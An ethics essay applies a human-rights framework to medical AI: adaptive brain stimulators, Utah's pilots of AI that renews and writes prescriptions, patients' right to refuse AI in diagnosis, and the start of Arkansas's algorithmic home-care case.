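In Parkinson's disease, both rights give reasons to use the device and reasons for caution. The disease damages the nervous system and takes away control over movement, and stimulation restores some function and control. Surgery carries serious risks, including bleeding in the brain and infection, but these are the same for constant and adaptive stimulation. To judge whether the software imposes an undue risk, we should compare it with constant stimulation, as the ADAPT-PD trial did, though imperfectly.

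"Control over one's body" can mean being able to move it as one wishes, or having a say over what others do to it. Liao's worry concerns the second, but he ties it to the moment a device is inserted, which is too narrow. The FDA approved the first of these stimulators in 2020 with the adaptive software installed but disabled, and a clinician can now enable it in someone who had the operation years ago. Nothing new enters the body, but the implant starts to treat the brain differently, so the patient should have to consent again.

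### An implant that only reports

Before the approval, the same implant could record the brain's rhythms for a clinician to read. Medtronic's *Scientific compendium BrainSense™ Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* presents this feature as a source of objective information about the patient's condition. The stimulator delivered a constant current, and the recordings did not affect it unless a clinician acted on them.

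The surgery is the same for both uses, so bodily integrity gives the same reasons for care at that stage. The monitor's software poses a much smaller risk to basic health, because the clinician can examine the patient, ask how she has been and disregard a mistaken reading. The drawback is delay, since levodopa can wear off several times a day and the clinician can respond only at the next appointment. For some conditions, such as epilepsy, a report would come far too late. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* describes an epilepsy implant that detects abnormal activity and stimulates the brain to prevent a seizure.

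Liao's four types separate implants that report from implants that decide, but a software setting can switch this device between the two. He would lock the monitor's algorithm too, because it could affect basic health and bodily integrity. That reason seems weak for software that only interprets a signal. A better reason is that a clinician comparing this month's readings with last month's needs to know that the software measured both in the same way.

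### Acting alone within limits

Liao warns that once an algorithm that decides is deployed, we may no longer be fully in control of it. The stimulator makes thousands of adjustments without human input, but only within a range the clinician has judged safe for this patient. The patient is awake, unlike someone in surgery, and can pause the software when she feels worse. So people can keep a good deal of control over an algorithm that acts without their input.

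How much control they keep depends on what the stimulator does within the limits. In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a patient who had long championed the technology describes weeks in which the stimulator kept dropping to its lowest permitted current, a level that was right for sleep. The patient explains that the software tends to lower the current when it doesn't detect a strong enough signal.

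A weak signal usually means the patient needs less current, but it can also mean the electrode has missed the signal, and the software reacts to both the same way. This is a failure of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking. The patient was undertreated even though the limits worked as designed.

This is one person's experience, but other evidence points to the same weakness. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a study of eight patients, reports that electrical interference in the recording led to unsuitable adjustments, though six of the patients chose to stay on the adaptive mode. In its summary, the FDA also tells clinicians not to use this mode in anyone with two stimulators, because one could respond to the other's current instead of the brain's activity.

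A patient in this position can pause the software and return to a constant current, but only a clinician can correct the thresholds. The lower limit should therefore be a level the patient could tolerate until the next appointment. Quick access to a clinician is also part of the control, and the FDA lists it among the measures that make the risks acceptable.

### "Adaptive" without learning

Despite its name, adaptive stimulation uses a locked algorithm, not an adaptive one in Liao's sense, because it does not learn in use. Given the same signal, starting current and settings, it always makes the same adjustment. Its output varies because the patient's brain activity varies, much as a thermostat responds to changes in temperature without learning from them. The algorithm is also very simple, so Liao's complaint that deep learning picks up only superficial patterns does not apply to it.

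Clinicians review the device's home recordings in the clinic, change the thresholds, and leave them fixed until they see a reason to change them again. This is close to Liao's staggered learning, except that a person does the learning as well as the checking. As with any locked algorithm, the fixed thresholds may stop suiting the patient as her body changes over months.

Researchers would like to reduce the clinician's role. New Atlas' *Brain pacemaker could help Parkinson's patients walk again* reports a trial in five people of a stimulator that follows each step the patient takes. The most useful signal came from different parts of the brain in different people, and finding it took detailed testing in the clinic. Doris Wang, a neurosurgeon on the team, says practical devices will have to discover and adapt to each person's signals with minimal help from clinicians. Such a device would be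 an adaptive algorithm in the strict sense. Limits on the current could still contain its mistakes, but nobody would have checked the rule it was using. It could instead propose new settings and wait for a clinician to accept them, which would keep most of the benefit.

### When switching off is hard

A patient loses little by pausing the adaptive mode, because constant stimulation continues. Turning the stimulator off is much harder, because the symptoms come back, and removing it takes another operation. This kind of dependence is not unique to algorithms. Two people left ADAPT-PD, for example, because they were unwilling or unable to go without their medication for the tests.

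Patients can refuse the algorithm because they can keep the treatment without it. If a company sold a stimulator that worked only in adaptive mode, a patient who distrusted the software would have to accept it or live with her symptoms. She would be free to refuse only in the sense that the partner in a bad marriage who has nowhere to go is free to leave. The review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* calls for fallback options as algorithms take over more of the stimulation, and on Liao's theory patients seem to have a right to one wherever it is feasible.

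*Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, a review of 36 papers, found that many users felt their devices gave them more control over their lives, while others disliked depending on technology and medical support. Some preferred to leave control of the device to professionals so that it would work safely. Handing over control can itself be an exercise of personal autonomy, provided that the patient can take it back.

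The case is harder when stimulation affects the judgement a patient would use to decide whether to pause it. The FDA lists euphoria and disinhibition among the possible effects of deep brain stimulation, whether constant or adaptive. A patient whose tremor gets worse notices and reaches for the handset, but one who has become euphoric may feel better than ever and see no reason to pause the stimulation.

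Psychiatric and personality changes from stimulation seem to be uncommon. In the ADAPT-PD trial, the psychiatric effects that clinicians attributed to adaptive stimulation were insomnia and one case each of apathy, slowed thinking and depressed mood, though the trial excluded people with more severe depression. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Consciousness Disorders; Technical and Ethical Considerations* cites a critical review that found the literature emphasizes personality change more than its likelihood warrants. However, *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* reports that some patients felt powerless or like a machine, while others felt liberated.

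A patient can agree in advance who may contact the clinic if her behaviour changes, and what the clinician should then do. It is less clear what to do if she objects at that point. Her objection still carries some weight even if the device influenced it, since levodopa and the disease itself also affect mood and motivation. One reasonable approach is to lower the current for a short time and ask her again. Doing so against her will would override her control over her own body, but briefly and reversibly. If she gives the same answer at both settings, the clinician should accept it.

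Adaptive stimulation makes a mood that depends on the current harder to trace, because it could come and go within a day, with no clinic visit to connect it to. But the implant records the current over each 24 hours, so a clinician could compare that record with a diary kept by the patient or her family.

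## AI that prescribes medicine in Utah

Two companies in Utah are testing AI that prescribes drugs to people the companies' doctors may never have met, whereas a clinician who sets the limits of a brain stimulator knows the patient who has it. Doctronic's AI has processed renewals of existing prescriptions since January 2026, and Nolla Health's AI has issued new prescriptions for acne since 5 October. Physicians check every prescription at first, but the state plans to let the companies phase out most of these checks.

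### What a patient does

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can relax a state rule for one company, for up to a year at a time, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state licensing division does not enforce the rule against practising without a licence when Doctronic's AI authorises a prescription renewal, and it does not discipline the physician named on the prescription for relying on the AI. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue.

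A renewal takes four steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software compares the photograph with Surescripts, a record of the prescriptions that pharmacies have filled.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests she should have had.
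4. It renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a drug or change a dose.

A case goes to a physician if the record shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the patient's answers conflict or suggest a complication. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI.

The AI can choose from about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled substances and injections. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but this is doubtful because the same memorandum mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

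Nolla's patients, adults with mild to moderate acne, fill in a medical questionnaire and scan their faces with an app that costs about $5 a month. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the software scores the acne, picks one of eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Utah waived its law requiring a licensed prescriber, though each prescription still carries a clinician's name. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists severe acne, pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the exclusions. The app refers patients to a doctor if its confidence in a recommendation is low, or if weekly check-ins show that the treatment isn't working.

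Nolla's drugs are mostly safer than Doctronic's, but its AI has a harder task. A doctor has already diagnosed the patients who ask Doctronic for a renewal, whereas Nolla's AI has to distinguish acne from similar conditions such as rosacea.

### Who can stop a bad prescription

Nolla's supervision has three stages:

| Nolla's patients | What physicians do | Who could still prevent a harmful prescription | Who could only discover it |
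|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve each prescription before it goes out | The physician, and to some extent the pharmacist | Nobody, if the physician does the job well |
| Up to the 500th | Review every prescription afterwards | The pharmacist, to some extent | The physician |
| After that | Review a sample | The pharmacist, to some extent | The physician, for sampled patients only |

The pharmacist can notice an interaction with another drug but can't check the diagnosis, because the prescription doesn't show the patient's face. The patient can stop using a cream that burns, but only after it has harmed her.

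Published accounts differ on how often physicians review the AI's prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. HealthDay describes weekly reviews, then a monthly check of at least 10%. The interval matters because a physician who finds a mistake the next day can often prevent most of the harm. An unsuitable acne cream does little damage in a week, but Doctronic's list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause bleeding that may need treatment sooner.

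In May 2026 the state office proposed that Doctronic's AI ask about bleeding before each renewal of these drugs and send any patient who answers yes to a physician. This rule can prevent harm without a doctor reviewing every case, but only if patients recognise signs of bleeding and report them.

Doctronic's first stage is longer than Nolla's. The agreement required physicians to approve renewals for the first 250 patients. The state later changed this to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, so that a good record with allergy tablets does not count towards heart drugs. In the second stage, physicians are supposed to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it is issued, and 5–10% a month after that. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second stage, which would be a much weaker check. Seven months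 after the launch, Doctronic was still in the first stage.

### What agreement with doctors can show

Most of the published evidence of safety is about how often doctors agreed with the AI. Before the launch, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone, in which the AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. Both company founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care differs from renewing long-term medicines.

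In the first five months of the pilot, the AI recommended renewing about 72 of every 100 prescriptions requested and referred the other 28 requests to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, or about six of every 100 requests, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and at least one physician considered renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

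The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it appears because a second physician examined only the cases that the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fair check would also have given second physicians some of the renewals that the first had approved. Another weakness is that the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

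Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the company says this figure comes from real-world cases, but NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* says it comes from internal tests. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. Utah does not seem to have published any results from Nolla's pilot yet.

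High agreement would be reassuring if the doctors had examined the patients themselves. A reviewer who reads the AI's summary has the same information as the AI, so if a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, both will miss it and agree. Reviewers who see the recommendation first may also defer to it, as some radiologists did. An agreement rate also counts a harmless difference over which cream to use the same as a dangerous mistake.

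The safety record so far has a similar limit, because physicians had to approve every renewal in the period it covers. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents and no disagreement between the AI and physicians rated above "minor-to-moderate" risk. This is evidence about the AI and a physician together, but the state wants to know whether the AI is safe without one.

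The first stage also includes too few patients to reveal rare mistakes. If Nolla's physicians found no harmful prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate 100 patients would all get harmless prescriptions about 5% of the time. If they found none among 500 patients, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, which may be acceptable for acne cream but not for a blood thinner.

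### Objections from doctors

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, which they had learned about only after it began. They argued that each refill requires a fresh assessment and that, without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that other medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. Physician review addresses the concern about the present stage, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later stages.

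The state office's better reply, in its memorandum, is that ordinary refills are often not careful either. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little review, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. The office acknowledges that this comparison is limited, because a pharmacist may know the customer and up-to-date information about a patient matters most in long-term illness.

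The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, objected in June that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe to use independently. It wants independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, and opposes renewals without a physician's prior approval until that evidence exists. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standard for practising medicine on its own. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, replies that the most likely side effects of its creams are redness, dryness and peeling. This seems to answer the worry about side effects for the drugs on Nolla's list, but not the worry about misdiagnosis.

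The objections had some effect. The state removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from Doctronic's list. Nolla met the licensing board before it launched, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of its prescriptions. It is still unsettled whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor who raised the question with ASCO AI in Oncology, said that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says only that the pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority.

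### Patients who have no doctor

Supporters argue that many people would get no care without the AI. The state office cites estimates that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. 890 KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports Nolla's claim that patients in Utah wait an average of 61 days for a dermatologist and that 11 counties have none.

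This argument has weight on Liao's theory because people have a right to health care. It is stronger for blood pressure pills than for acne cream, since untreated high blood pressure can destroy the capacities that people need to pursue a good life, and mild acne rarely does. But mistakes with blood pressure pills are also more dangerous, so the access argument for autonomy is strongest for the drugs that carry the most risk.

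The figures also overstate what the software can do. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem of untaken medicines to difficulty in getting a prescription, and even that share includes people who cannot afford the drug. Doctronic also sells video visits with a physician for $39, so some of its users could see a doctor without travelling. The AI saves them money and time, but they could get care without it.

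Improving access is also a better reason for the first stage than for the third. The AI can take the history at midnight, in the patient's own language, and give a physician a case that is nearly ready to approve. How much removing the physician would add depends on how long approval takes and how scarce physicians are, which Utah could measure during the pilot. Access is a weak reason to give up physician approval if patients wait only an hour longer for it, but a strong one if they wait a week. The state office does not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it scheduled most of those measurements for the later stages.

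### Whether sampling is enough scrutiny

Reviewing a sample of prescriptions, like having a specialist check a sample of cleared eye photographs, lets the state or the company stop the programme but not a particular prescription. Such a review can also take a long time to reveal a problem.

If one prescription in 200 is harmful and the AI issues 1,000 a month, five patients a month receive a harmful prescription. A 10% sample will include none of the five about 59% of the time, even if the reviewer would recognise every one. After six months the chance that the samples have missed them all falls to about 4%, but by then 30 people have had a harmful prescription. Sampling is therefore a poor way to detect rare, serious errors, though it works well for frequent ones.

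Sampling alone therefore falls short of the distinct scrutiny that Liao's argument requires, but the staged design as a whole comes closer. It tests the software on real patients while a physician can still intervene, and Doctronic needs the office's approval to move to the second stage. The office also demands more evidence where a mistake would be more harmful and harder to undo.

The stages have a gap, however, because they track the number of patients or prescriptions but not changes to the software. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals now that physicians have found some of its referrals overcautious. The state office says it is in no hurry for that change. This is wise because the physicians' approvals are evidence about the cautious version. Under Liao's staggered learning, developers would check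 and lock a less cautious version before using it. Utah could go further by requiring each significant update to start again at the first stage, at least for the riskier drugs.

The reviews would also help more if some of the physicians decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, and if some spoke to the patient to find out what the questionnaire had missed.

### What the patient agrees to

Nobody has to use either service, and a patient can ask Doctronic for a human at any time. That makes the loss of individual review more acceptable than if a clinic imposed it. Whether the patient has consented to the loss depends on what she knows. Before a renewal, Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with an AI, how it will use her data and where to complain. It does not have to tell her whether a physician will see her prescription before the pharmacy does.

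The omission matters because the answer changes from one stage to the next and the prescription carries a physician's name. A patient who reads that name on the label could reasonably believe the physician had reviewed her case. The state office says that a physician approves each refill either directly or through a protocol set in advance. That may be a defensible way to assign responsibility, but most people would not call approval by protocol a review.

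Nobody yet knows how often either AI makes a serious mistake on its own, and even a well-informed patient can only accept risks that somebody has measured. Even if she consents, the company and the state must still keep the risk low, because she keeps her right not to face undue risks.

The state office has recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their health records or take a free video call, and that it record why they decline. This gives patients a real alternative when they decide. The company could do the same for each prescription by telling the patient that no doctor has checked it and offering a check first at no extra cost. If the check cost $39 and the renewal $4, the current charge according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, many patients who declined the check would do so because of the price, not because they preferred the AI.

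## The proposed right of patients to refuse AI

Patients in Utah choose whether to sign up for an AI prescription. Liao's premise that we can decline an algorithm's advice applies to the people who use the algorithm, and hospital patients usually don't use it themselves. His proposed right to decide whether to use a health application clearly covers an app on a patient's own phone. It is much less clear whether it lets patients tell a radiologist not to use software on their scans.

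### The 2020 proposal

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed in 2020 that patients should be able to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they wrote that a patient could insist that physicians alone make the diagnosis or the plan, but could not refuse all AI equipment. They set aside treatment that an AI controls, such as robot surgery. They gave three grounds for the right.

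One argument for the right is that physicians help patients work out what they value and act on it. A singer who would rather risk cancer than lose her voice may only realise this when a doctor asks about her work. This is a strong reason to let patients refuse an autonomous algorithm that chooses a treatment, but a weak reason to let them refuse software that helps a doctor read a scan, since the doctor can still have that conversation. It is also a weak reason to let them refuse the eye test, which answers a factual question and leaves treatment for later. Language models can now discuss a patient's priorities at length, so the argument increasingly depends on patients wanting a person to do it.

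Bias and opacity are another ground for a right to refuse. An AI may work less well for some groups, and often nobody can explain a particular output. This ground is stronger against an autonomous algorithm, because a doctor who uses software as support can give her own reasons and catch some of its mistakes. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that the difference is modest, however. Refusing helps only if the doctor would do better. Patients from groups that developers left out of their testing have the best reason to doubt the software, and Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, 2026) call refusal in such cases a rational response to uncertain evidence.

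But patients cannot refuse an algorithm they never encounter, such as the one that helped to determine which American patients got extra care.

The remaining ground for the right is reasonable concern about what AI in health care will do to society. A patient might fear, for example, that doctors will lose their skills or that a few companies will control medicine. This ground applies about equally to both kinds of algorithm, because software that only advises can also erode doctors' skills. The right can be worth protecting even if a single refusal changes nothing, just as we protect votes even though a single vote changes nothing. Ploug and Holm now think concern about society is the best justification for the right. On this view, the right protects the patient as a political actor, provided that her concerns are rational and satisfy "public reason", which roughly means that they rest on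 considerations other citizens could accept.

### A right without a test of reasons

Iñigo de Miguel Beriain, a Spanish legal scholar, replied that patients should have the right, but that it should rest on social pluralism and personal autonomy rather than on whether their concerns are rational. If only rational concerns count, he argued, somebody must judge each patient's ideology or religion. His view seems better. Hospitals do not ask Jehovah's Witnesses to prove that their objection to blood transfusion is reasonable, and it would be odd to ask that of patients who refuse AI.

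The comparison fails in one respect. A patient who refuses blood asks the surgeon to hold back, whereas a patient who refuses AI asks the doctor to do more work, perhaps less well. If any reason is good enough for refusing, we need some other way to limit what patients can demand. De Miguel Beriain sets three limits. The right gives way when:

- respecting it would conflict with the physician's duty not to cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment;
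- it would cost too much to implement;
- it would deprive other patients of their own right to adequate care.

These limits rarely matter for decision support as long as doctors can still work without it. They matter far more for an autonomous algorithm, because a patient who refuses it needs a doctor instead, and clinics often adopt such algorithms where doctors are scarce. So the right tends to be hardest to honour where the worries about values and bias are strongest.

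### What refusal costs

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, give figures for one kind of refusal. In their Scottish study, GEMINI, human readers examined every mammogram in the usual way. Software then flagged scans that it would have recalled and they had not, and people looked at those again. Among 10,889 women, routine reading found 106 cancers and the extra check found 11 more. It also led to 44 recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer.

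A woman who refused the extra check would therefore give up about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a missed cancer found, and would avoid about a 4 in 1,000 chance of a needless recall. A reasonable person could accept or refuse the check. The benefit is also uncertain, because de Vries and colleagues do not yet have three years of follow-up.

If a clinic offered screening only with the software, refusing the software would mean refusing screening, and giving up the chance of finding any of the 117 cancers, nearly 11 per 1,000 women. The loss would be more than ten times as large as in the previous case, for the same objection. This supports Yu's (2026) point in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* that a right to refuse is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists. Respondents to a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare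 AI use (PEG-AI)*, raised the same worry. One asked what would happen if AI became the standard and humans lost the skill to report scans.

The cost to the hospital depends on how many people refuse. At the rate in the MASAI trial, about 1.12 readings per woman, screening 100,000 women takes 112,000 readings. If 500 of them refused AI and had two human readers, radiologists would do about 440 extra readings, an increase of 0.4%, which is hard to call too expensive. But a clinic with no doctor who can do the reading would have to find one for the first patient who refused. Whether patients can refuse may then depend on staffing decisions that managers made years earlier.

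### A second opinion, perhaps from another AI

Three years after their original proposal, Ploug and Holm argued that refusal protects patients poorly. A patient who refuses AI avoids its mistakes but cannot get them corrected. She also gives up its benefits, and as the benefits grow, fewer people will be willing to refuse. Ploug and Holm therefore want patients to have a right to a second opinion on an AI diagnosis, which the health service would have to arrange.

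The second opinion could come from another AI if it was independent of the first. The argument is stronger for an autonomous algorithm, because a locked algorithm cannot check itself, whereas a patient whose doctor used decision support can ask the doctor to reconsider. Ploug and Holm would extend the right to decision support too, because automation bias can leave the doctor without an independent view.

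A second AI would help a patient who is worried about accuracy or bias, but not one who wants a doctor's help in deciding how to live with an illness, or who objects to AI in medicine altogether. It therefore cannot replace the right to refuse.

As Ploug and Holm acknowledge, it is also unclear what makes two AI systems independent. Suppose the first system has missed 100 cancers and the second usually misses one in ten. If their errors were unrelated, the second would find about 90 of the 100. If both had learned from similar images and the second missed 60 of the same cancers, it would find only 40. Someone also has to decide which system is right when the two disagree.

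The bigger weakness is that a patient has to ask for a second opinion. People usually do so when they doubt the first, and a patient whom the eye test wrongly clears has no reason to doubt the result. GEMINI suggests a better arrangement, since the software there checked the human readers' work without any woman having to request it. A clinic could likewise have a second system check every all-clear from an autonomous algorithm, instead of having specialists read a sample. Another AI might also give an opinion within minutes, whereas patients today can get a second opinion only when treatment is not urgent.

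The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* describes a longer list of rights that Ploug, Holm and three colleagues proposed in 2025. Besides getting a second opinion, patients could ask for an explanation, give or withdraw consent, and refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without their consent. The last right is the easiest to defend because it covers people who have not sought care, such as those whose public posts an algorithm searches for signs of illness.

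### A clinician's thinking aids

Temsah and colleagues are more sceptical of a general right to refuse. They hold that patients have strong claims over what clinicians do to their bodies, who receives their health information, and decisions that directly affect their care. Patients' claims over the tools a clinician uses to think are less clear. Nobody thinks a patient may forbid her doctor to consult a textbook, for example. Temsah and colleagues, who write about language models used under a clinician's supervision, think these models are more like a trainee who takes part in an operation. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing about a trainee's involvement, especially when it affects responsibility or how well the operation goes.

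The argument weakens the right to refuse decision support but barely affects the right to refuse an autonomous algorithm, which doesn't aid anyone's thinking. Privacy is an exception, because a patient can object to a hospital sending her records to an outside company regardless of what the software does with them. The line between advising and deciding is also hard to draw when doctors defer to the software, and Temsah and colleagues accept that their analysis should treat software differently if it materially influences an important decision.

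They also distinguish a patient's claim that a hospital not use AI on her from a claim that it provide another service instead. Hospitals should usually respect the first claim where it is safe and feasible. The second is harder to justify because it uses staff and money, and it does not extend to a complete parallel system without AI.

The law on this point is also unsettled. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, which examines British health care, says patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but professionals decide how to analyse samples. It is therefore unclear whether a patient could stop an AI from analysing her samples. European data protection law gives people some rights against automated decisions, but *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* finds no explicit right of this kind for patients in either European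 Union or Council of Europe law.

Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, propose graduated requirements for notice and consent. Low-risk software would require only a general notice, and patients need not have a choice. For software of intermediate risk, such as a program that listens to a consultation and writes the notes, the clinician would ask for simple agreement. Autonomous algorithms, and those that clinicians tend to follow uncritically, would require full informed consent. Patients could refuse software in the last two groups even if this made their care riskier.

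The rule sensibly groups advice that doctors rarely question with algorithms that decide. It would be difficult to apply, because it is hard to measure how much doctors defer to algorithms.

### What patients want

The largest survey is by Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. In 2023 they surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. One question, which 12,652 answered, asked who should make a diagnosis if AI and physicians were equally accurate:

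| Preferred arrangement | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% |
| Both, with physicians deciding | 72.9% |
| Both, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| Both, with AI deciding | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

The patients were whoever filled in a form, often in a radiology department, so the percentages do not represent any population. AI has also improved a great deal since 2023, but greater accuracy may not change many minds. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a 2024 survey of 1,534 patients at a breast clinic, 61% accepted a radiologist and an AI reading their mammogram together, and 66.9% rejected AI as the only reader. Even if AI were more accurate, 66.1% would want a radiologist. Attitudes differ between countries, and *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* reports a Swedish study that found strong support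 even for AI reading mammograms alone.

Fewer researchers have asked about refusal itself. Pruski, Woolley and Withers (2025), in *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, surveyed 179 members of the public and 130 health professionals in Wales. Most of the public respondents thought patients should be able to refuse AI in their care, and most of the professionals thought clinicians should be able to refuse it in their practice. The 21 members of American patient councils whom Stein and colleagues surveyed were close to neutral on opting out (3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5) but strongly opposed letting AI decide on treatment by itself (1.38). The council group was small, highly educated and almost entirely white. Respondents in both surveys cared a great deal about keeping a human in charge.

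When patients have a real chance to refuse AI, very few do. In GEMINI, 93 of 17,421 women (0.5%) opted out, and in MASAI the share was even lower. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that 43 women opted out of a London study that analysed about 9,300 cases. But women in all three studies had at least one human reader even if they accepted AI. The low refusal rates fit the surveys, in which most people accept AI that works with a doctor, but they are weak evidence of how many would refuse AI that replaced one.

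Some patients might skip screening if they could not refuse AI. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a survey in which women chose between imaginary screening programmes. Replacing one of two human readers with AI lowered predicted attendance among women who had attended before by 5.3%, compared with adding AI to both readers. Twelve per cent of all respondents said they would not attend under any of the AI options they chose, though some of them might not have attended anyway. People often overstate in surveys what they would do, but if even a small part of this effect is real, offering no alternative could lead to more deaths than allowing the few refusals would.

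### Personal autonomy and basic health

Liao's test is whether human beings as such need diagnosis without AI to pursue the basic activities. It seems they don't. They need an accurate diagnosis for their basic health, and enough say over treatment to direct their own lives. A doctor who uses software and then discusses the options with the patient can provide both. The Fundamental Conditions Approach therefore gives little support to a general human right to diagnosis without AI.

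The Fundamental Conditions Approach gives more support to refusing AI in particular cases than to a general right to refuse it. If the aim of the right, in Liao's sense, is that patients keep control over the direction of their lives, a proper conversation with a doctor may be enough when software advises. When an algorithm chooses the treatment, patients may need the power to refuse the algorithm and see a doctor. For a device inside the body, the right to bodily integrity is a further reason to allow refusal.

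Liao also counts freedom of thought and religion among the human rights, so a patient whose convictions forbid care by AI may refuse even decision support. Since she has a separate right to health care, it seems that the hospital should then offer her treatment without the software when a doctor can provide it without much burden on others.

Refusing AI may damage a patient's health, and Liao does not rank basic health against personal autonomy. But the conflict is smaller than it looks, because her right to basic health requires others to offer her care and not expose her to undue risk, without requiring her to accept the care. A competent adult can give up a small or even a large chance of finding a cancer without anyone violating her rights, provided that she knows roughly what she is giving up.

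The theory gives patients less room to refuse AI when the refusal burdens other people, because those people's rights can then count against the patient's. This supports de Miguel Beriain's limit for cases where one patient's refusal would deprive others of adequate care. It gives weaker support to his limit on cost, because saving money justifies restricting refusal only if the money saved would protect somebody's rights.

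Parents who refuse AI for a child are also in a weaker position, because they are exercising their own autonomy at the risk of the child's health. If the software is clearly better than the available doctors and the illness is serious, the hospital should be much more willing to overrule them. Yu points out that adolescents may welcome AI when their parents do not, which is another reason not to treat the parents' refusal as final.

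The same concern for basic health supports a right to be offered a fully automated diagnosis. Ploug and Holm argue that patients should have this right where such a diagnosis is likely to be better than one with human participation, even if no doctor can explain it. On Liao's theory, withholding it from people who want it would need a strong justification. Patients in a district with no eye specialist would probably gain more from this right than from a right to refuse AI.

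## Home-care hours set by an algorithm in Arkansas

In January 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care. Unlike a woman who refuses AI at a breast clinic, who can usually still have people read her scan, they had no human alternative. Liao mentions their case briefly as an example of the damage a faulty algorithm can do. It is also a good test of his claim about control, because officials could have stopped the algorithm at any time.

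### From a nurse's judgement to a category

Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for carers who help people to live at home. The Arkansas programme, ARChoices, served about 8,000 disabled and frail elderly people. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes one of them, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands. She needed help to get out of bed, bathe, use the bathroom and go to the yard sales she loved.

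Nurses used to interview each person and decide how many hours of home care they needed. They had done this for about 17 years and commonly awarded up to 56 hours a week, according to a summary of a ruling by the Arkansas Supreme Court (2017). From 2013 they also filled in a computerised assessment called ArPath. At first, ArPath determined only whether a person qualified for the programme, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*.

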